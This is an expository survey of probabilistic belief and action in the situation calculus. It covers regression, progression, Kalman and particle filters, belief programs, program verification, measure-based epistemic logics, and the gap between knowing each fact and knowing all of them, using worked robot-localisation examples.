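The continuous model defines the robot's degree of belief after any list of actions, but the integral becomes harder to calculate as the list grows. Each noisy move adds another unknown distance, so after n noisy moves the integral runs over n + 1 variables. If a program tries 100 values of each variable, one noisy move takes 10,000 evaluations, and ten take 10²². A working robot may make thousands of moves, so it needs a better method.

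### Regression

Regression turns a question about where the robot is now into a question about where it started. Suppose the robot's initial belief about its distance h to the wall is uniform between 2 and 12, and it then moves exactly 1 unit towards the wall. By the successor state axiom, h is at most 9 now if it was at most 10 at the start. The robot's initial belief in that was .8, so its belief that h is now at most 9 is also .8.

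For a longer history, the method removes one action at a time, starting with the last. An exact move changes the statement, as above. A sensor reading does not change the statement, but multiplies the density by the likelihood of the reading. Suppose the robot backs off exactly 2 units and its sonar then reads 8. Belle and Levesque show that the robot then believes h is at most 5 to the same degree that it would have believed h was at most 3 if the sonar had read 6 before the move. If the sonar's error variance is 4, this degree of belief is about .045.

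In the discrete case, their rule for a reading multiplies the belief in each exact value of h by the likelihood. When h is continuous, all those beliefs are 0, so the continuous rule uses the density instead. The method also works when the robot stops at the wall. Belle and Levesque point out another advantage in *Regression and Progression in Stochastic Domains*. Quantities that are independent at the start often become correlated after a few actions, but a calculation that goes back to the start can still treat them as independent.

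Belle and Levesque's *PREGO* presents a system of the same name that does regression automatically. The user describes the starting density, the effects of actions and the likelihoods, then asks for the degree of belief in a statement after a list of actions. PREGO rewrites the question as a quotient of two integrals and estimates them by *Monte Carlo sampling*. It draws starting distances and movement errors at random and checks for each draw whether the rewritten statement is true.

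In one example, the sonar reads 5 and the robot then tries to back off 2 units, with an error variance of 1 in its movement. PREGO gives .476 as the belief that h is at most 7. If the sonar's error variance is 4, the exact value is about .464, and the difference is sampling error. The paper's text describes the 4 as a standard deviation, but a standard deviation of 4 would give about .37.

PREGO rewrites questions quickly, taking 6.7 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time for a question about a million noisy moves. Estimating the integrals takes longer, but a belief after 96 noisy moves took only 472 milliseconds. Belle and Levesque compared this with a discrete version that had 100 starting positions and three possible outcomes for each move. That version took about 50 minutes to handle ten moves because it went through all of the roughly 5.9 million combinations (100 × 3¹⁰). The comparison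 is better evidence for sampling over enumeration than for continuous models over discrete ones, since a program could also draw random samples from the discrete version.

### Progression

A robot that uses regression must keep its whole history and go back through it for every question. Progression instead replaces the starting belief with the updated one after each action, so the robot can discard the action. *How to Progress Beliefs in Continuous Domains* (Belle and Levesque, 2014) shows how to do this in the continuous model when the theory is *invertible*, meaning that one can calculate the previous value of every fluent from the current values.

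They give conditions that guarantee this. Each action must map the old values of a fluent one-to-one onto the new ones. The fluents must also have an order in which the change in each depends only on its own old value and on earlier fluents. The successor state axioms may refer to situations only through fluents.

A move that halves the distance to the wall is invertible, because the old distance is twice the new one. But a move of 4 units that stops at the wall is not invertible, because if h is now 0, it could have been any distance up to 4 before the move. The updated belief then has an atom at the wall, which the density p cannot represent.

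Belle and Levesque progress a belief by replacing h in the starting axiom with the formula for its old value and multiplying by the likelihood of the action. This gives the right beliefs in their examples, but the general theorem lacks a factor. Suppose a robot moves 2 units towards the wall but never covers more than half the remaining distance. Its new distance is h/2 if h was at most 4, and h − 2 otherwise, so the action is invertible. The robot's belief that h is now at most 2 should be .2, its initial belief that h was at most 4. The published substitution gives a density of .1 everywhere from 1 to 10 and, after normalising, a belief of only .11. It ignores that the action squeezes the stretch from 2 to 4 into half its length, so the density there has to double. The error cancels when an action stretches or squeezes all distances by the same factor, as halving does.

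Each noisy move adds a fluent that stands for the unknown distance covered, so the updated theory grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. It stays within a constant size if the likelihoods are normal distributions and the robot knows any conditions that the effects and likelihoods depend on, such as whether the floor is wet. The unknown distances can then be merged into one, because a sum of normal errors is also normal. In an example with two position coordinates, the program always integrates over three variables, instead of n + 2 after n noisy moves.

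Liu and Belle (2024), in *Progression with Probabilities in the Situation Calculus*, object that results of this kind give little guidance on how to store and compute the updated belief. They study beliefs about finitely many yes-or-no facts, so their results do not cover densities. Listing the probability of every combination of facts and updating the list always works, but 30 facts already have about a billion combinations. Storing one probability per fact takes much less space, but only works while the facts are independent. If a robot switches on a lamp whenever a window is closed, the lamp and the window are no longer independent. Liu and Belle therefore use graphs that record which facts depend on each other, and find conditions under which the graphs stay compact after noise-free actions.

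### The Bayes filter and the Kalman filter

Roboticists usually update beliefs with a *Bayes filter*, which does for a density what progression does for a logical theory. Gammelli and colleagues use the convention that the robot first moves and then takes a reading. If f is the old density, each round has two steps:

- **Predict:** g(y) = ∫ m(y | x) f(x) dx, where m(y | x) is the density of ending at y after starting at x.
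- **Update:** apply Bayes' rule for densities to g, with the likelihood of the new reading.

The first step is a convolution when the movement error is the same everywhere. Each round integrates over only the previous position, however long the robot has been running. This depends on the *Markov assumption* that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the next move and reading. A sonar that reads too high all day because of a loose mounting breaks the assumption if the state is only h. The designer can fix this by adding the sonar's bias to the state.

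The filter still needs a way to store the density. If the starting belief and all the errors are normal, and the state changes by a linear rule, the density is always a bell curve, described by its mean and variance. The *Kalman filter* updates these two numbers directly. Suppose the robot's belief about h has mean 10 and variance 4. The robot tries to move 2 units towards the wall, with an error variance of 1. Its sonar, which has an error variance of 4, then reads 7.

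The move subtracts 2 from the mean and adds 1 to the variance, which gives a predicted mean of 8 and a predicted variance of 5. The reading is 1 unit below the predicted mean. The filter corrects the mean by a fraction of this difference, called the *gain*. The gain is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted variance and the sonar's variance, which is 5/(5 + 4), or 5/9. The new mean is 8 − 5/9, or about 7.44, and the new variance is 5 × (1 − 5/9), or about 2.22.

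| Stage | Mean | Variance | Belief that h is at most 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 | .31 |
| After the move | 8 | 5 | .67 |
| After the reading | 7.44 | 2.22 | .85 |

The new variance does not depend on the sonar reading. A reading of 20 would move the mean to 14.67, and the variance would still be 2.22, although such a surprising reading is evidence that something is wrong. A bell curve also cannot represent the atom left by a collision, or a belief divided among three identical doorways.

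When the state changes by a nonlinear rule, extended versions of the Kalman filter approximate that rule with a linear one. *Range-based 6-DoF Monte Carlo SLAM with Gradient-guided Particle Filter on GPU* (2025) states that these filters tend to accumulate linearisation errors quickly, but that engineers still prefer them for many real-time tasks because they are efficient.

### Grids and particles

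A *grid filter* stores one probability for each cell of a grid and updates them much as the discrete model updates its weights. It can represent several peaks and give contact with the wall a separate cell. The number of cells limits its use, as the earlier example of a robot in a room showed.

A *particle filter* represents the belief with a collection of sample positions called particles. For the robot at the wall, it works like this:

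1. Draw, say, 1,000 positions at random between 2 and 12, and give each a weight of .001.
2. When the robot moves, move each particle by the intended distance plus its own random error. Particles that reach the wall stop there.
3. When the sonar returns a reading, multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of that reading at its position, and normalise the weights.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new collection from the old one, choosing each particle with a probability equal to its weight. Give all the new particles equal weights.

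The belief that h is at most 9 is then approximately the total weight of the particles at 9 or less. A particle's weight is not the robot's degree of belief in that exact position, although the calculation resembles the discrete model. With 2,000 particles, the initial weights would be half as large, but the robot's belief would be the same. After step 4, a particle at the peak of the density has the same weight as one far out in the tail, so only how closely the particles are packed shows where belief is high.

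Particles can represent an atom. After an exact move of 4 units towards the wall, about a fifth of the particles are at exactly h = 0. But step 4 also puts several copies of a particle in the same place, and these do not represent an atom. A program therefore cannot identify atoms just by looking for particles that coincide.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of particles. With 150 random draws, an estimate of a belief of .7 has a standard error of about .04, and with 100,000 it has one of about .0015. Beliefs about small regions are harder to estimate. The robot's initial belief that h is within .05 of 5 is .01, but there is a 22% chance that none of 150 particles will fall in that range, in which case the program would estimate the belief as 0.

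Recent systems use very different numbers of particles. *RANT* (2026) describes a team of robots that explore rainforest, each with 150 particles for its position and heading. The particles start near a first GPS position, so they do not have to cover the whole forest. The standard deviation of the simulated movement error is proportional to the distance covered in each control cycle. This has the drawback described earlier when a journey is divided into short moves. Running twice as many cycles over the same straight path lowers the predicted standard deviation by about 29%, even though the robot moves no more accurately.

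The 2025 mapping system uses 100,000 particles in real time on a graphics processor. It builds a map while estimating the sensor's pose, which has three position coordinates and three angles. A regular grid of 100,000 points in six dimensions would have fewer than seven values for each coordinate. The system therefore also uses the gradient of the likelihood to move particles towards poses that fit the readings, so it depends less on chance.

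A robot may also have to locate itself without knowing roughly where it started. *VLG-Loc* (2025), which locates robots on maps of labelled footprints, describes the standard approach as drawing poses uniformly over the map and scoring each by the log-likelihood of the observation. In *A Fast Robot Localization Method Based on Monte Carlo Sampling*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) test a particle filter in a simulated maze where many places look alike. They report that their vehicle can locate itself fairly accurately with four range sensors and no information about its heading.

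### Belief inside a program

Belle and Levesque's *ALLEGRO* uses a method like a particle filter to run robot programs that can test the robot's beliefs. It keeps a collection of weighted sample states and updates it after each action. The actions do not need to be invertible, because ALLEGRO can stop a sample at the wall as easily as move one across open floor. Unlike most particle filters, the published interpreter does not redraw its samples, so after many readings a few may carry nearly all the weight.

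With 100,000 samples, the time per action stayed roughly constant over sequences of up to 500 actions, while PREGO ran out of memory at that length. But regression was faster for only a few queries about a sequence of 50 actions. Belle and Levesque recommend regression for checking plans and progression for long-running programs.

ALLEGRO's estimates provably approach the correct values as the number of samples grows, but the convergence theorem does not give how many samples a particular program needs. If a loop stops when a belief exceeds .8 and the true belief is .799, sampling error can easily make it stop too early.

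The programmer also has to choose tests that the robot can pass. A loop that runs until the robot is sure that h = 5 will never end if belief has a density, because Bel(h = 5) is 0 after every reading. The test has to include a tolerance, such as "belief that h is within .1 of 5 is above .9". In the style of ALLEGRO, a program that brings the robot to 5 might be:

```
(until (> (bel (< (abs (- h 5)) .1)) .9)
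  (until (> (conf h .05) .9) (sonar))
  (let ((diff (- (exp h) 5)))
    (nfwd diff)))
```

Here `bel` is a degree of belief, `exp h` is the mean of h, and `conf h .05` is the belief that h is within .05 of its mean. The inner loop uses the sonar until this belief exceeds .9. The robot then tries to move forward by the difference between the mean and 5, and the outer loop checks whether it has arrived.

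Suppose the standard deviation is .1 for the sonar's error and .03 for the wheels' error. If the robot starts with a uniform belief, the inner loop ends after 11 readings. One move then raises the belief that h is within .1 of 5 to about .98, and the program stops.

The same program would never stop with less accurate wheels, such as those in ALLEGRO's example, whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The outer loop tests the belief that h is within .1 of 5 only right after a move, when that belief would be at most .08. The sonar's accuracy matters too. If its error had a standard deviation of 2, the robot would need over 1,000 readings to locate itself to within .1 with a belief of .9, but only 11 to do so to within 1 unit.

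Belle and Levesque's own program has the same structure but an easier goal, a belief above .8 that h is between 2 and 6. They print a run in which the robot makes its first move after two readings, which does not fit their stated error model. The inner loop requires a belief above .8 that h is within .4 of its mean. Reaching that would take more than 40 readings if the error has a variance of 4, and more than 160 if it has a standard deviation of 4.

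### Choosing a position and an action

The program above uses the mean of h to decide how far to move. This works when the density has one peak, but it can fail when there are several. Suppose the robot has a belief of .45 that it is near h = 3 and .55 that it is near h = 9, each with a standard deviation of .5. The mean is 6.3, and the robot is almost certain that it is not near there. The highest peak is at 9, and the belief that h is within 1 unit of 9 is about .52.

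Which estimate is better depends on how much errors of different sizes matter. The mean gives the smallest average squared error, about 9.2 in this example compared with 16.5 for the peak. If an estimate is useful only when it is very close to the true position, as when the robot reaches for a socket, the peak is better here. In a maze with similar corridors, the mean of two clusters of particles may lie inside a wall.

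*RANT* uses the weighted mean of its particles. Its printed formula also averages headings as if they were ordinary numbers, so two equally weighted particles facing 1 degree and 359 degrees would give 180 degrees, the opposite direction. A program can avoid this by treating the headings as arrows of equal length, averaging the arrows, and taking the direction of the result.

A robot can often do without a single estimate by comparing the *expected utility* of its possible actions. If U(a, x) is the value of doing action a when h is x, the expected utility of a is

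EU(a) = ∫ f(x) × U(a, x) dx.

Suppose the robot's distance to the wall, h, is uniform between 2 and 12, and the robot gains 1 point for each unit it moves towards the wall but gets −4 points in total if it hits it. If it treats the mean, 7, as its true distance and moves 7 units, it has an even chance of hitting the wall and an expected utility of 1.5. The best choice is to move 4 units, with an expected utility of (4 × .8) − (4 × .2), or 2.4.

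A threshold such as .9 could also come from this formula. If grasping an object is worth 1 point when the robot is within .1 of the right place and −9 points otherwise, trying is better than doing nothing exactly when the robot's belief that it is close enough exceeds .9. Under a density, a penalty for being at one exact position has no effect on expected utility, however large the penalty, so a designer who wants the robot to avoid a hole in the floor must model the hole as having some width.

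### Checking programs before they run

A designer may want a guarantee that a program will do its job. In *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, Liu and Lakemeyer (2022) study questions such as whether a robot looking for coffee will almost certainly become sure, eventually, that it has reached it. In their example, positions are whole numbers and the coffee is at 2. The robot senses repeatedly until it is confident of its position, then tries to move 1 unit east. The move succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The loop is meant to end when the robot believes with probability 1 that it is at position 2.

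As printed, this loop cannot end, for the same reason that the program above fails with inaccurate wheels. It tests the belief only after a move, when at least two positions always have positive belief. A reading can make the robot certain that it has reached the coffee, but the program then moves the robot again before testing the belief. The designer therefore has to check separately whether the robot will become certain and whether the program will stop. The robot can also be certain but wrong, because it treats its coffee sensor as perfect. One unit away from the coffee, the sensor reports coffee a tenth of the time.

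Liu and Lakemeyer prove that the general verification problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer every such question correctly. This is true even when every action has finitely many outcomes, the robot gives positive belief to only finitely many states, and the effects of actions do not depend on the state. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether any input makes a simple random machine accept with at least a given probability, which was already known to be undecidable. Verification remains undecidable without sensors if effects may depend on the state in a limited way. It is not known whether an algorithm exists if neither effects nor likelihoods depend on the state. Particular programs can still be verified, and Liu and Lakemeyer identify a decidable special case.

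Another approach is to hide the probabilities from the robot's planner. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) links a simple program without probabilities to a detailed one with noisy actions. The simple program might contain one action, "go to the wall", which the detailed program would replace with a loop of moves and sonar readings that ends when the robot's belief that it is at the wall is high enough. Hofmann defines a *bisimulation* between the two, a correspondence in which each program can match the steps of the other. If the designer can establish one, an ordinary planner can work with the simple program while the detailed program handles the uncertainty.

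## Probability measures over whole possible worlds

The continuous model defines its density over a fixed, finite list of numbers, such as the robot's distance h from the wall and its sideways position v. This works for a robot in front of a wall, but a warehouse robot may have to track any number of boxes, and a robot that decides when to use its sonar has to reason about its own uncertainty. Three logics published in 2023 address these needs by defining belief over whole possible worlds.

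### What a list of numbers leaves out

The continuous model needs a separate fluent for each box's distance, so if the robot does not know how many boxes the warehouse holds, no finite list of fluents is long enough.

A different difficulty arises when a robot has to reason about its own beliefs, for example to use its sonar when it is aware that it is unsure of its position. The axiom for its starting belief gives only the density p(ι, S₀), which describes what it believes in the actual starting situation. Its beliefs about its own beliefs also depend on the density it would have in every other candidate situation. A designer can add axioms to specify these densities, but proofs about nested beliefs then become long. Belle and Lakemeyer (2017), in *Reasoning about Probabilities in Unbounded First-Order Dynamical Domains*, remark that even elementary questions about knowledge, without probabilities,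 can take several pages to settle in the situation calculus.

Liu and colleagues argue that the continuous model cannot express mixed distributions, because it integrates over purely continuous values. In their example, a robot's distance h from the wall is uniform between 10 and 11. The robot drives exactly 10.5 units towards the wall, and the wall stops it if it started too close. Feng and colleagues make the same criticism with a starting belief that is already mixed, with .2 at h = 0 and the other .8 spread evenly between 1 and 9.

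The criticism is correct for starting beliefs, but the continuous model can handle atoms that actions create. After the move of 10.5 units, it gives a belief of .5 that h is 0. Belle and Levesque count the handling of difficult combinations of weights and densities among their model's main strengths.

A designer can use this strength to give a robot a mixed belief before it has done anything. The earlier robot, for example, is .3 sure that it is docked at h = 2. The theory can have a yes-or-no fluent for being docked, with probability .3, and an independent h that is uniform between 2 and 12. Every history then begins with a made-up action that sets h to 2 if the robot is docked and otherwise leaves h alone. After this action, the robot has the right mixed belief. However, its past now includes an event that never happened, which the designer has to remember when asking what the robot believes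 about its history.

### A set of densities as the robot's state

Belle's 2023 logic keeps the finite list of fluents. A world in it specifies the value of every fluent now and after every possible sequence of actions. Before the robot acts, there is one relevant world for each vector of fluent values, so a density over vectors is also a density over worlds.

The robot's state of belief is a *set* of such densities. The robot believes a statement to degree r if every density in the set gives that statement probability r. A statement about the robot's beliefs is itself true or false, so it can appear inside another belief statement.

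Suppose the set contains two densities, one uniform in h and one uniform in 1/h. The first gives "h is at most 9" a probability of .7 and the second gives it .93. The robot therefore does not believe the statement to degree .7, or to any other single degree. In Belle's logic it is also certain that it does not believe the statement to degree .7, which logicians call *negative introspection*. A program could use this property to test whether the robot lacks a definite opinion and needs more information.

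For theories with several kinds of fluents, Belle suggests summing over the discrete ones and integrating over the continuous ones. This covers a theory with a continuous h and a window that is open or closed, which the continuous model could already handle. It does not cover a single fluent whose distribution has both an atom and a density. For simplicity, Belle assumes purely continuous distributions in the definitions that follow.

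One of Belle's example sentences fails because of a single point. It is meant to allow any density spread over the range from 0 to 10, and it requires the belief that h is at most x to be nonzero for every x in that range. But x can be 0, and every density on the range gives "h is at most 0" a probability of 0. As printed, the sentence therefore rules out all the densities that Belle lists as satisfying it. Requiring x to be greater than 0 fixes the error.

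### Measuring sets of worlds

Feng and colleagues use a probability measure, which assigns probabilities directly to sets of worlds. A finite list of numbers can no longer identify a world, because their worlds can interpret functions such as salary(x), which has a value for each of infinitely many people. The degree of belief in a statement is the measure of the set of worlds where the statement is true. This definition contains no sum or integral, so it works the same way whether the measure has atoms, a density or both.

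This scheme covers the ordinary case of a robot with one uncertain distance, h. One can choose a single world for each value of h, give sets of these worlds the same probabilities as the corresponding sets of distances, and give all other worlds a total probability of 0.

The designer doesn't have to describe the measure in full. As in Belle's logic, the robot's state is a set, here of measures, and any measure that fits the designer's statements may belong to it. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that believes each person's salary, except A's, is uniformly distributed between 1,000 and 2,000. The agent therefore believes to degree .1 that B earns between 1,200 and 1,300. If this is all it believes, it has no degree of belief about A's salary.

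These statements also do not determine how the salaries are related. To show that the statements are consistent, Feng and colleagues use a measure under which everyone except A earns the same amount. Under that measure, the probability that B and C both earn at most 1,500 is .5. If the salaries are independent, it is .25, although the belief about each person is the same.

In another of their examples, a particle's position at each time t follows a bell curve with mean t and variance 1. Since there are uncountably many times, there are uncountably many uncertain quantities. The designer can connect them by adding that every weighted sum of positions at finitely many times also follows a bell curve. This makes the positions a *Gaussian process*, a standard model in machine learning.

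Negative introspection fails in this logic because Feng and colleagues evaluate a belief about a belief one measure at a time. In the example with .7 and .93, the robot doesn't believe "h is at most 9" to degree .7, but it isn't certain that it doesn't, because by the first measure alone it does. Feng and colleagues accept this because their rule guarantees exactly one state in which a given statement, believed to a given degree, is all that the robot believes.

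### Adding moves and sensors

The static logic has no actions, so Liu and colleagues add them in a logic called PS, for "probabilistic situation calculus". A world in PS again specifies what is true after every sequence of actions, and the robot's state is again a set of measures. If the state were a single measure, the robot would know its exact degree of belief in every statement, which Liu and colleagues consider too strong an assumption.

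Each noisy action has up to three arguments: one that the robot chooses, a discrete outcome that it cannot observe, and a real-valued outcome that it cannot observe. PS admits only worlds in which the likelihoods of the outcomes total 1 for every action and every history. For a move with intended distance x and actual distance y, this means

∫ l(move(x, y)) dy = 1.

If the action also has a discrete outcome, the requirement applies to the sum of these integrals over all the discrete outcomes. For example, a robot's wheels might jam with probability .1 and otherwise cover an uncertain distance. The discrete outcome is then whether they jammed.

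The requirement does not apply to sensors. PS requires only that their likelihoods can be integrated, so it would still allow the close/far sensor whose two likelihoods add up to 17/15 at some distances.

In PS, the degree of belief in a statement after a noisy move is an average over worlds. For each world, PS computes the probability of the outcomes that would make the statement true there. To average these probabilities, it groups worlds by probability and multiplies each probability by the measure of its group, as the Lebesgue integral does with positions. This method doesn't require worlds to have an order or length. Belle and Levesque had thought that integrating over situations made little sense because situations have neither.

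The first step can fail in some worlds. The successor state axiom for h is not a condition on every world in PS, but something that the robot believes to degree 1. There are also erratic worlds in which h changes in arbitrary ways after a move. In one of these, the distances that would bring h to 9 or less might form a set like Vitali's, which has no length. Liu and colleagues therefore use two numbers for any set of outcomes:

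- The *outer measure* is the lowest value that the probabilities of measurable sets containing it approach or reach.
- The *inner measure* is the highest value that the probabilities of measurable sets inside it approach or reach.

The inner and outer measures of an interval are equal, but a set like Vitali's has inner measure 0 and positive outer measure. The robot believes a statement to degree r only if both measures, averaged over all worlds, equal r. This requires the worlds where they differ to have a total probability of 0. A robot that believes the successor state axiom to degree 1 meets this condition for ordinary statements about h, because it gives the erratic worlds a total probability of 0.

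After a sensor reading, PS multiplies each measure by the reading's likelihood and divides by the normaliser. It discards any measure whose normaliser is 0 or infinite. This step improves on the continuous model when the designer has left the starting belief open. Suppose h is uniform either between 2 and 12 or between 10 and 12, and the sonar's error never exceeds 2 units. A reading of 5 is impossible under the second distribution, so PS keeps only the first.

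If PS discards every measure, the result is worse than the undefined beliefs of the continuous model. Suppose a robot has a single measure, uniform in h. Every reading from the perfect sensor described earlier has a normaliser of 0, so PS discards that measure and leaves the set empty. A condition on "every measure in the set" is trivially true of an empty set, so the robot now believes every statement to every degree.

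### Stating a belief through "h is at most x"

PS has no weight or density for the designer to write down, so the designer describes a belief about h by giving its cumulative distribution function F, in a sentence of the form "for every x, Bel(h ≤ x) = F(x)". F must approach 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right, never fall, and take the upper value at any jump. Liu and colleagues list only the two limits as conditions, but no measure fits an F that breaks either of the other two.

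In their main example, F(x) is x − 10 between 10 and 11, so h is uniform over that range. The robot tries to move 2 units towards the wall, and its error has a variance of 1. In a world where h starts at x, it ends at 9 or less if the wheels cover at least x − 9. That has a probability of about .84 when x is 10 and .5 when x is 11. The average over all starting distances is

Bel(h ≤ 9) = ∫₁₀¹¹ (probability of covering at least x − 9) dx ≈ .6844.

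The sonar then reads 8. Multiplying by the likelihood of this reading and normalising gives about .3075/.3144, which Liu and colleagues report as .9778. They give the "spread" of the sonar's error as .25, which must be the variance, because a standard deviation of .25 would put the belief above .9999. The continuous model gives the same two degrees of belief because both calculations reduce to the same integrals over the starting distance and the distance covered.

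The cumulative form is more useful for the exact move of 10.5 units. If h started between 10 and 10.5, the wall stops the robot and h is now 0. If h started between 10.5 and 11, it is now between 0 and .5, still with a density of 1. The new belief is therefore:

| Value of x | Bel(h ≤ x) after the move |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 |
| From 0 up to .5 | .5 + x |
| .5 or more | 1 |

The jump of .5 at x = 0 is the atom. The paper's formula has two slips here. It gives both 0 and .5 at x = 0, and no value between .5 and 1.

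PS can apply the same kind of sentence to infinitely many quantities at once. Liu and colleagues describe an infinite ladder on which the height of rung x is uniform between x and x + 1. After an action raises every rung by exactly 4, the height of rung x is uniform between x + 4 and x + 5. They also describe an infinite row of boxes, where the number of balls in each box follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, with mean 6. The robot sees somebody add balls but cannot tell how many, and its belief about the number added is Poisson with mean 3. Its belief about the number in each box then becomes Poisson with mean 9. Under the axioms as written, the same unknown number is added to every box, so the counts become dependent even if they were independent before.

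### Knowing each and knowing all

All three logics define knowledge as belief to degree 1, which has an odd result when position is continuous. If h is uniform between 2 and 12, the robot believes to degree 1 that h is not exactly 5, so by this definition it knows that h is not 5. The same is true for every other number. Yet the robot does not know that h differs from every number. It believes that to degree 0, because h equals some number in every world.

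Wherever the robot is, one of the things it "knows" must therefore be false. Belle and Levesque had already allowed false knowledge, but only for a robot that had wrongly ruled out its actual position, whereas the robot here has made no mistake.

The gap between "each" and "all" can affect a program. Suppose the floor is wet from 9 to 12 units from the wall, and the robot should speed up only if it knows that it is not on the wet part. Consider two ways to write the test:

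- for every wet position x, the robot knows that h is not x;
- the robot knows that, for every wet position x, h is not x.

The first test succeeds even though the robot believes to degree .3 that it is on the wet floor. The second test correctly fails, because the robot believes only to degree .7 that it is on dry floor. Feng and colleagues prove the point with a similar example, in which every statement in a family has probability 1 but the probability that they are all true is 1/2.

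The step from the first test to the second is an instance of the *Barcan formula*, named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus. The step fails even though each statement "h is not x" is false only in the worlds where h is x, a set with probability 0. "For every wet x, h is not x" is false throughout the union of these sets. If there were countably many of them, countable additivity would give the union probability 0, but there are uncountably many, and their union has probability .3.

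The step is valid when x ranges over a countable collection. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that knows, of each person, that Joe is not that person's father also knows that Joe is nobody's father, even if there are infinitely many people.

In Belle and Lakemeyer's discrete logic, a robot that knows each statement in a family also knows that all of them are true together. The robot knows a statement exactly when it is true in every world with positive weight, so if each statement in the family is true in all of those worlds, the whole family is too. A measure without atoms gives no single world positive weight, so there is no such fixed set of worlds to check. Each known statement may fail on a different set of worlds with measure zero, and the union of these sets need not have measure zero.

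### A lottery with a ticket for every position

Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox* raises a related problem for people who identify outright belief with high probability. Suppose we fully believe anything with a probability of at least .99, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets. Each ticket has a .999 probability of losing, so we believe that each one will lose. We also believe that one ticket will win, so our beliefs cannot all be true.

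Raising the threshold to 1 solves the problem for Kyburg's lottery, because no ticket is certain to lose. But Harper and Hajek, in *Full Belief and Probability*, credit Patrick Maher with pointing out that similar difficulties arise even if full belief means a probability of exactly 1. The robot's position raises these difficulties because it is like a lottery with a ticket for every real number from 2 to 12, in which each ticket has a probability of 1 of losing.

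In Kyburg's lottery, the probability that all the tickets in a group lose falls by .001 with each ticket we add, so the conjunction of even two statements we believe is less probable than either one. In the robot's lottery, the probability stays at 1 for any finite or countable group of tickets. The robot can combine any finite number of things it "knows" and still know the result, as Liu and colleagues prove for PS. A program that draws conclusions from finitely many premises will therefore never derive a contradiction from the robot's knowledge. The conflict appears only when a sentence quantifies over all the real numbers.

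One response is to keep a separate record of the worlds that the robot considers possible, as the 1999 discrete model did, and to define knowledge as truth in all of them. The Barcan formula is valid again, because there is one fixed set of worlds to check. But the designer has to say which worlds are possible. For a single distance, a natural rule is that a position is possible if the robot has positive belief in every interval around it, however short. For worlds with infinitely many fluents, the designer would first have to define which worlds are close to each other.

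Harper and Hajek describe a different response by Bas van Fraassen, who treats conditional probability as basic and does not simply equate full belief with probability 1. For example, if the robot supposed that h was either 5 or 13, it would be certain that h was 5.

The other option is to accept the result and read "knows" as "is almost sure", meaning with probability 1. This seems adequate for most robot programs, as long as the programmer puts "for every x" inside the scope of "knows" and not in front of it. Keeping a separate record of possible worlds would not make the robot learn faster. A reading from a Gaussian sonar never reduces a positive density to 0, so it rules out no position under either definition of "knows". But a designer who wants to state what the robot has ruled out still needs the record.

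### Work from 2024 to 2026

Reasoning in the static logic of Feng and colleagues is undecidable in general, and several later papers return to discrete beliefs or limit the language in other ways.

Feng and Lakemeyer (2024), in *Probabilistic Multi-agent Only-believing*, study several agents with beliefs about each other. One agent may know, for example, that another believes a statement to a degree above .5. Each agent attaches weights to combinations of a world and the other agents' states of belief. Those states are built the same way but with one less level of nesting, so the definition isn't circular. Feng and Lakemeyer prove that only countably many combinations can have a positive weight, so two robots in this logic cannot have uniform beliefs about a continuous distance. A continuous version would need a way to measure sets of states of belief as well as sets of worlds.

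Liu and Belle (2026), in *Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting*, look for a faster way to answer questions about nested beliefs. They consider only combinations of finitely many yes-or-no facts. A program first translates what the agent knows into a circuit. This step can take exponential time, but it happens only once, and the program can then answer many questions quickly. If an agent knows only that it is holding object A or object B, their method confirms that the agent knows it doesn't know which. Under some assumptions, the same method computes degrees of belief by counting cases with weights. Liu and Belle also extend it to actions with a form of regression.

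*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) keeps probability measures on possible worlds. Its logic can express that after an action, the probability that an agent knows a statement rises, falls or equals .25. The paper identifies parts of the language for which a program can decide in polynomial time whether a sentence can be true. Its analysis covers models in which each world leads to only finitely many others, so it does not extend to a robot whose wheels may move it any real distance.
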